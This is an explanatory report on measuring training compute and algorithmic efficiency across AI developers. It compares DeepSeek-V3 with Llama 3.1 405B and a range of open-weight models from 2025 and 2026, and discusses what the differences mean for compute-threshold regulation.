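# How much AI developers differ in the capability they get from the same training compute

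## How training compute and algorithmic efficiency are measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that it grew four- to five-fold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024. Companies keep raising it because more training compute usually makes a model more capable. But two developers can use the same amount of training compute and end up with models of different ability, because they chose different architectures (the internal designs of the models), gathered different data or used different training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability these choices yield per unit of training compute. Comparing developers' algorithmic efficiency requires figures for both compute and capability,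 and both are hard to get.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten. For example, 1e25 means 1 followed by 25 zeros. The largest training runs probably passed 1e26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

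For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a simple rule gives the total. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For every training token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI trends), the computer must calculate two things for each layer of the model: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation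 costs roughly as much as the forward pass. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, has a training compute of 6 × 1e10 × 2e12 = 1.2e23 FLOP.

The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented model had 80 billion parameters in total but used 10 billion for any one token, the answer would still be 1.2e23 FLOP. Using the total would overstate the compute eightfold.

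The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once, but this hardly matters for typical training. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8e25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06e25 from a detailed count.

Most training compute goes into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then develops reasoning, instruction-following and other skills. It used to add little compute, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. A full count has to include both phases, and it can still miss some of the compute behind a model, such as the compute for a stronger model whose outputs served as training data.

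### Estimating compute from the hardware

Developers often keep parameter and token counts secret. The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

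Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed close to 1e15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 4e14 FLOP per second. A thousand of these chips would need 300,000 seconds, about three and a half days, to train the hypothetical model above.

A developer can calculate its own training compute precisely. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, lets companies use either method so long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are less precise because they often have to guess inputs. When they guess only some of them, the two methods still usually agree within a factor of two, but for many leading models they have to guess nearly all of them. Epoch AI labels the estimates in its public database by precision. With 90% confidence, the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate,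 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time.

These errors carry over into any comparison of developers. If an outsider estimates that a model took 3e25 FLOP to train when its developer used 1e25, the developer looks a third as efficient as it is, and no one could detect the mistake from the model's test scores.

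When a model's training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores, using the compute that other models, preferably ones of similar algorithmic efficiency, needed to do equally well. This can give a sensible estimate of compute, but it is useless as evidence on efficiency because the method assumes the model's efficiency from the start. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of compute against test scores.

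### Putting a number on capability

The usual evidence of a model's capability is its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark cannot rank models across several years because it covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near the top on an easy one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty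 should score 50%, and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all these values together and place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

Epoch AI's capability scale has arbitrary units, set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150, according to its *Methodology* page. When the scale launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The time horizon is a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete.

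Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about compute, release date or developer, so researchers can plot it against training compute without having assumed a relationship between the two. But a single index hides real differences in what models do well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change which developer looks more efficient. A developer that tunes its models to well-known benchmarks will also look better than it should.

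### The scaling curve and the compute multiplier

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models that share a recipe should fall roughly along a rising line, called the scaling curve. Where the curve is straight, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in capability.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, popularised the "compute multiplier" as a way to describe better training recipes. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 shifts the whole curve of capability against cost sideways, so that 40% costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. Amodei's version is in dollars and includes gains from better hardware. A multiplier measured in FLOP includes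 only gains from the recipe. It is the factor by which one recipe cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability, compared with another recipe.

Effective compute is training compute times the recipe's compute multiplier relative to a stated reference recipe. If developer A needs 3e24 FLOP to reach an ECI of 140 and developer B needs 1e24, B's recipe has a compute multiplier of 3 relative to A's. If B then trains a larger model with 2e24 FLOP, the run's effective compute is 6e24 FLOP with A's recipe as the reference, so A would need 6e24 FLOP to match it. With B's own recipe as the reference, the run's effective compute is 2e24 FLOP.

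The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimates that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Such a figure means little without its reference point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a different paper from the study by Erben and colleagues with the same main title, adds that the reference includes a measure of performance as well as a model. The same recipe can therefore have one multiplier for predicting text and another for solving mathematics problems.

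Converting a capability gap into a compute multiplier requires the slope of the curve that relates capability to training compute. Ho and colleagues write this curve as C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the quality of the recipe. If two recipes have the same slope, the compute multiplier is exp(Δb / k), where Δb is the difference in their quality. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168 on the paper's original scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and its successor GPT-4o scores 1.77, a gap of 0.17. If two developers used the same compute and their models differed by that much, the better recipe would have a multiplier of about 2.8. The slopes for individual families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the same gap could mean a multiplier from 2.3 to 4.1. Ho and colleagues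 distrust the lowest slope, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to drop it.

All of this assumes that the curves are parallel, but some scaling experiments suggest that a new recipe can also change the slope. If so, the multiplier depends on the size of the run. With a curve 10% steeper than the reference, the multiplier grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, so a twofold advantage at 1e23 FLOP becomes a 3.2-fold advantage at 1e25. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assume parallel curves because they lack the data to test it.

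### Three comparisons that people confuse

The clearest evidence of how much developers differ at a given time comes from comparing models that two companies released within a few months of each other and trained with nearly the same number of FLOP. Any gap in capability comes from the companies' training recipes or from errors in the compute or capability figures.

Comparing models from different years measures how fast the field improves rather than how much developers differ. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Suppose that is right, and that developer B matches developer A's model a year later with a quarter of the compute. B looks four times as efficient, but if A kept pace with the field, it could now do the same, and B's apparent advantage would be due entirely to the later release.

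Estimates of the yearly trend can be wrong if they ignore differences between developers. One earlier estimate relied on the assumption that all companies are equally efficient at any given date. One of the researchers behind it has since called this assumption "clearly false" in an Epoch AI newsletter, and accepted that it could make the measured trend much too fast or too slow.

Models within one Llama family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so Ho and colleagues could use them to estimate the slope of capability against compute. The slope doesn't show how Meta compares with its rivals. This method works only within a family, because companies change their recipes between generations. Some companies also train their small models on the outputs of their large ones, which is called distillation, so Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data.

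### Why the size of the differences matters

Governments have begun to pass laws that place duties or limits on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and requires its developer to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. Compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. This approach relies on similar compute producing roughly similar capability.

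The European Commission described training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when it chose 1e23 FLOP as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. How imperfect it is depends on how much developers differ in the compute they need to reach the same capability. If companies working at the same time are within a factor of two of each other, a compute threshold misclassifies only the models close to it. If they differ by a factor of ten, one company can build with 1e24 FLOP what its rivals need 1e25 FLOP to build, and so avoid the duties that a 1e25 threshold places on them.

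Enforcement has the same problem. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since the developer may have under-reported it. This check would also flag a very efficient developer, and a regulator can distinguish efficiency from under-reporting only if it knows how much honest developers normally differ in the performance they get from the same compute.

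## DeepSeek-V3 compared with Llama 3 and the leading American models

The best-known large gap in algorithmic efficiency is between two models released in 2024. In July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, at the time the strongest model whose parameters anyone could download. In December DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat it on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Both companies published their parameter and token counts, so outsiders can calculate the compute with unusual confidence.

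### The compute behind the two models

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 = 3.3e24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The companies trained on similar amounts of text, so almost all of the gap comes from the number of active parameters.

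*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) gives a more detailed count of training compute, at 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. The simple rule gives only 222 billion for V3 because it leaves out some arithmetic that V3 does an unusual amount of. The more detailed figures bring the totals to 3.7e24 FLOP for V3 and 3.8e25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which lowers the ratio slightly, to about 10.

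The gap in chip-hours is nearly the same. Training V3 took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800s, including 2.66 million for pre-training. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could sell in China under the first American export controls. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, which cites Meta's documentation.

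DeepSeek multiplied its GPU hours by a rental price of $2 per hour to get the widely reported figure of $5.6 million. As DeepSeek points out, this covers only the final training run. Interconnects guesses that pre-training experiments took two to four times as much compute as the reported run. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion.

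Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had hidden part of its compute, but Epoch AI looked into this in January 2025 and found no evidence for it. The token count is normal for a model of this size, and the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high. An H800 can perform about 1.5e15 operations per second in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek mostly used, so the reported hours imply that the chips ran at only about 23% of peak speed. If DeepSeek had underreported its hours, the implied speed would more likely be unusually high.

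This check can't detect every kind of under-reporting. Amodei notes that outsiders can verify the size of a published model but not how many tokens its developer trained it on. If DeepSeek had used twice the tokens and hours it reported, the calculated utilisation would still be 23%. But under-reporting could explain the whole gap with Meta only if DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 170 trillion tokens, more than ten times what Meta used, and no one has offered evidence of anything close to that.

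### How the models scored

The table gives scores on four widely used tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GPQA has PhD-level science questions, and MATH has competition mathematics problems. The scores for Llama 3.1 70B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and the rest come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Epoch AI estimated the compute figure for Qwen2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

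| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | 88.5 | 75.9 | 59.1 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 88.6 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3e24 | 86.0 | 66.4 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9e24 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | undisclosed | 87.2 | 72.6 | 49.9 | 74.6 |
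| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | undisclosed | 88.3 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 |

V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are level on MMLU, and V3 leads on the other three tests. Small differences mean little, because results depend on how the tester words the questions. GPT-4o scored 49.9 on GPQA in DeepSeek's tests and 53.6 in Meta's. DeepSeek also used only 500 of the MATH problems. Still, DeepSeek's scores for the 405B on these four tests are identical to Meta's own, so the 70B can reasonably go in the same table.

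Llama 3.1 70B looks like a less efficient use of compute than the 405B. Meta used about twice as much compute to train it as DeepSeek used for V3, yet it scored lower than V3 on every test in the table, by 12 points on GPQA. Epoch AI makes the same comparison and attributes the gap to architecture and possibly to better data.

Meta deliberately trained its smaller Llama 3 models, including the 70B, for much longer than makes the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's scaling experiments suggested that the best use of 3.8e25 FLOP was a model of about 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and that the ideal number of tokens grows roughly as the 0.53 power of compute. By that rule, the best use of the 70B's 6.3e24 FLOP would have been a model of about 165 billion parameters trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, but Meta trained 70 billion parameters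 on about 15 trillion. However, the 6.3e24 FLOP figure makes the 70B look more efficient than it was, because Meta used the 405B to improve the smaller models during post-training and the figure excludes the 405B's compute.

Post-training also makes V3's scores harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers written by an early version of R1, its reasoning model. When DeepSeek tried this on an older model, that model's score on the MATH sample rose from 74.6 to 83.2. Some of V3's 16-point lead over the 405B in mathematics therefore probably comes from training on a stronger model's answers.

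Base models, which have been through pre-training only, avoid this problem. DeepSeek tested both companies' base models under the same conditions and found them about equally good at predicting text. On the Pile, a large collection of text, the 405B needed 0.542 bits per byte and V3 needed 0.548, where lower is better. The 405B scored higher on a reading comprehension test, by 56.8 to 51.3. V3 was much better at mathematics and code, scoring 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH and 65.2 to 54.9 on the programming test HumanEval.

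The compute multiplier therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. Judged by text prediction, V3's recipe has a multiplier of a little under 11 relative to Meta's. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that GPQA scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 1e24 FLOP. At that rate, V3's 8-point lead on GPQA would be worth another factor of 4.6, which brings the multiplier to about 50. This second figure is rough, because the slope comes from models by many developers and V3's post-training inflates its lead. The text-prediction figure is the better measure of pre-training.

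### What made V3 cheaper

Some of DeepSeek's techniques cut the number of operations per token, some drew more capability from each operation, and some made each operation cheaper. Only the last group leaves algorithmic efficiency unchanged, because it doesn't affect how much capability each operation yields.

The mixture-of-experts design cut the number of operations. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every token passes through all the parameters in every layer. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the largest block of parameters with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. A small component called a router scores the other 256 and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. By Epoch AI's calculation, these 256 experts per layer hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of those parameters, or about 20 billion,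 and the rest of the model brings the total to 37 billion. A dense model of V3's full size would have needed about 6e25 FLOP to train on the same text.

Routers tend to pick a few experts too often, which leaves the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, which falls when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is underloaded. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. In a trial with 21 billion active parameters, this method improved text prediction slightly, from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte, and raised the HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3.

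Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when people use the model. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. While generating text, the model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, and DeepSeek's method compresses them. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues. The method adds arithmetic to training, which probably explains much of the difference between the 222 billion and 250 billion FLOP per token. It may still help efficiency by producing a better model, since DeepSeek's earlier experiments found that it outperformed the memory-saving method Meta uses. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those experiments.

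DeepSeek also tried to get more learning out of each token. During training, V3 predicts the next two tokens at each position instead of just the next one. In a trial, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 but lowered the MMLU score by about a point. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text and removed more repetition, but it gives no figure for how much the data contributed. The contribution could be large, since Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale, with few changes to the architecture.

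DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. To limit the resulting rounding errors, it rescaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results in a more precise format. In trials of about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. One multiplication counts as one FLOP in either format, so the technique lowers the cost of training without changing the FLOP count.

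The remaining engineering dealt with the extra communication between chips that the mixture of experts required. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to one another. Epoch AI estimates that just delivering tokens to their experts could have taken 11 days of a 55-day run over the slower network links, and training needs several such transfers. DeepSeek had the chips calculate while data was in transit and limited how many machines each token could visit.

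Dividing FLOP by chip time shows how DeepSeek's engineering affected throughput. V3's pre-training ran at 3.3e24 / (2.66e6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4e14 FLOP per second per chip. Llama 3.1 405B ran at 3.8e25 / (30.8e6 × 3,600), also about 3.4e14. Eight-bit arithmetic and clever networking let DeepSeek match, but not exceed, the throughput of Meta, which had faster connections and no experts to coordinate. Nearly all of the gap in chip-hours therefore comes from the gap in FLOP. Which technique contributed most to V3's efficiency is debatable, according to Interconnects. However, the mixture of experts clearly did the most to reduce the FLOP count.

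### Allowing for design choices and dates

A factor of 11 overstates DeepSeek's lead over its rivals, because a large part of the gap reflects one cautious decision at Meta. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models by 2021. Meta knew about the design but chose a dense model for Llama 3 because it expected training to be more stable. It reversed that decision within a year, using mixture-of-experts in Llama 4, released in April 2025.

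Llama 3.1 405B also used a lot of compute for its scores, even for a dense model. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B, another dense model, with about a fifth of the compute. It came within about three points of the 405B on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA and beat it by six on MATH, although it was much worse at predicting the text of the Pile. V3 used 2.4 times less compute than Qwen2.5 72B and scored three to ten points higher, a clear advantage but a much smaller one than it had over Llama 3.1 405B.

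V3 also came out five months after Llama 3.1. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, it falls by a factor of about 1.8 in five months. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio from 11.5 to about 6.5. The remaining gap still includes the effect of Meta's decision to build a dense model.

In the same essay Amodei argued that V3's low cost was normal. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had been trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". If training costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei also put V3 about a factor of two behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that a model at V3's level should have cost half as much as one at Sonnet's level. Together the two factors make a cost about eight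 times lower "on trend".

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, so by this estimate V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei's figure for Sonnet's cost is too vague to tell whether it did, but he thought V3 was "on-trend at best".

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argues for export controls that would limit DeepSeek's supply of chips. He supplies all the main inputs himself: Sonnet's cost, the yearly trend and the factor of two, which rests partly on Anthropic's internal tests. The public scores are mixed. Sonnet leads V3 by six points on GPQA and by 50.8 to 42.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but trails by 12 points on MATH. If V3 was no worse than Sonnet, the expected saving falls from eightfold to about fourfold. V3 would then have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. That weakens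 his argument, but V3 still doesn't look like an 11-fold leap. His trend also includes savings from cheaper hardware, so it can't be applied directly to FLOP.

Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reached a similar view. It rejected the claim that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, but its best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about six months in software efficiency. At a fourfold improvement per year, a six-month lag means needing twice as much compute for the same capability. The estimate is a judgement, because it compares V3 with models whose compute is secret.

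By a rough calculation, DeepSeek could have been anywhere from less efficient than Anthropic to more than twice as efficient. Epoch AI thinks Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1e25 and 4e25 FLOP, or three to twelve times V3's compute. Going by Amodei's dates, Sonnet was trained seven to ten months before V3. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, that gap accounts for a factor of about 2.7, which leaves a ratio between 1.1 and 4.5. If V3's capability also lagged by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, the ratio falls to between 0.6 and 2.3.

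### R1 and o1

DeepSeek's next model, R1, seemed to show another tenfold gap in training compute, this time with OpenAI. R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published results for R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total training compute at 4e24 FLOP, most of it from V3's pre-training, and o1's at a speculative 4e25.

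The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI's database gives an estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP based on test scores, a method that requires assuming how efficiently the developer used its compute.

That assumption can fail badly for an efficient developer. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the estimate was 4.6e24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0e24. If the method overestimated GPT-4o's compute by as much, o1 took about 9e24 FLOP, and the tenfold gap shrinks to about twofold. DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's release of an o1 preview four months earlier, which showed that the approach worked.

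### How far one pair of models can take the argument

The comparison of V3 with Llama 3.1 405B establishes that two capable developers, working within months of each other, can differ about tenfold in the compute they use for models of similar general ability. The compute figures are accurate enough to support this conclusion, and DeepSeek tested both base models in the same way. The difference matters for regulation because the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP covers Llama 3.1 405B but not V3, which scored as well or better on most tests.

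The tenfold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B overstates the usual difference between developers, because V3 attracted attention for using surprisingly little compute, while Llama 3.1 405B used an unusually large amount for its scores. Comparing one model from each company also can't show whether a gap reflects lasting skill or a single good or bad decision. Meta's dense design made Llama 3.1 405B look inefficient, but a company could remove that handicap by changing its architecture in the next generation.

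## Models of 2025 and 2026 trained with similar compute

Since DeepSeek-V3 came out, several Chinese companies have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and have published the two counts needed to work out pre-training compute. Most of these models took between 2e24 and 1e25 FLOP, so they can be compared at roughly matched compute.

### Open-weight models with published counts

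The active parameters and training tokens in the table come from the developers' reports: the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, *Kimi K2* (2025) from the company Moonshot, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Compute is estimated as the product of these two counts and the usual factor of six, which gives 6 × 1.3e10 × 3.2e13 = 2.5e24 FLOP for V4-Flash. The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets.

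| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8e24 | 146.2 (144.5–147.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
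| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 | 154.4 (152.2–156.1), July 2026 revision |

Epoch AI's data has no score for V4-Flash as DeepSeek first released it, only for the revision of 31 July.

The true totals are probably somewhat higher, because the rule of six leaves out part of the arithmetic of attention, which added about 13% for V3, and all of post-training. The undercount matters most for V4-Pro, whose estimate is only 3% below the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. An undercount as large as V3's would put it above the threshold, although V4's attention design skips some of the omitted arithmetic.

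Active parameters have grown little since V3, but total parameters have grown a lot. V3 had 18 total parameters for every active one, while Kimi K2 had 31 and V4-Pro 33. Developers can enlarge a model this way when compute is fixed, because extra experts that most tokens don't use take up memory but add almost nothing to the FLOP count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose developers made this trade explicitly. Starting from a budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, they raised the number of routed experts from 192 in their previous model to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion.

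### Developers compared at about the same date

The scores in the table track release date much more closely than compute. V4-Flash used the least compute but has the highest score, because the scored version came out 19 months after V3. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year in the earlier trend for models without reasoning training. A few months between two releases can therefore hide a difference between their developers or make one appear where none exists.

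Kimi K2 is best compared with the revised V3 that DeepSeek released 110 days earlier, in March 2025. Their pre-training compute differs by about 10% if DeepSeek kept the original base model. Kimi K2 scores 140.6 and the revised V3 scores 137.1. Epoch AI's two trends imply a gain of between 1.8 and 4.2 points over 110 days, so Kimi K2's later release could account for its entire 3.5-point lead.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model released on 6 November that year, and DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, are a closer match. V3.2 has the same number of active parameters as V3. *GLM-5* reports that DeepSeek needed 944 billion tokens of extra training to switch V3.2 to a form of attention that uses less compute. That is about 6% of V3's original total and brings V3.2's compute to roughly 3.5e24 FLOP. If Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking on K2's base model, as the name suggests, its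 compute is 3.0e24 FLOP. The two models score 146.1 and 146.5, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

Three of these companies released models within 17 days of one another in April 2026. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 scores 150.9, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores 149.2. V4-Pro has the lowest score, although it probably took the most pre-training compute of the three, unless the other two companies trained new base models after GLM-5 and Kimi K2. The order is different on tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. V4-Pro scored 67.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7 and GLM-5.1 scored 63.5, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which took the scores from DeepSeek's own report.

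These gaps are small partly because the companies use similar methods. GLM-5 uses two attention designs that DeepSeek published. Moonshot, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek all now train with versions of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text) that helps models learn more from each token. Combining published methods still takes work. When Zhipu AI first tried DeepSeek's compressed attention with Muon, the HumanEval score fell from 38.5 to 33.5. Changing how Muon handles the attention layers raised it to 36.7.

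The table also includes only companies that published their counts and did well, so developers outside it may differ more. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released four days after V4-Pro, scores 142.5, nearly seven points lower. The gap could just as easily come from a smaller training run as from a worse recipe.

ECI is a poor tool for converting a gap in points into a compute multiplier, because the result depends heavily on which models the conversion is based on. V4-Flash and V4-Pro share a recipe and differ 3.9-fold in compute. Their revised versions, released two weeks apart in the summer of 2026, score 154.4 and 155.2. At that rate, a two-point gap between developers would correspond to a 26-fold difference in compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 405B differ sixfold in compute and by 3.5 points. At their rate, a two-point gap would correspond to a 2.8-fold difference.

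The index differs so little between V4-Flash and V4-Pro because post-training and long reasoning can make up for a smaller base model on many tests. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash matches Pro on reasoning tasks if it can use more thinking tokens, but trails it on tests of knowledge. The Pro base model answers 55.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and the Flash base model answers 30.1%. A developer could therefore look very efficient on an index of reasoning tests but ordinary on a test of facts.

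### DeepSeek compared with its own earlier models

The best-documented comparison between models from the same developer is V4-Flash against V3. DeepSeek tested the base models of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro under identical settings, so differences in post-training or testers cannot affect the result. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests, lower on six and the same on one. It scored 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, but trailed 57.4 to 60.5 on MATH and 56.8 to 63.9 on the programming test BigCodeBench.

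V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. It has almost two thirds fewer active parameters (13 billion, compared with 37 billion), but DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens.

V4-Flash and V4-Pro show how scores rise with compute under the newer recipe, which allows a rough estimate of its compute multiplier over V3.2. On MMLU-Pro, the score rises from 68.3 to 73.5 with 3.9 times the compute. If that trend holds at lower compute, the V4 recipe would reach V3.2's score of 65.5 with about 1.2e24 FLOP. V3.2 took about 3.5e24, so the multiplier is about 2.9. The same calculation gives about 1.5 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.8 on MATH, where the newer recipe comes out worse.

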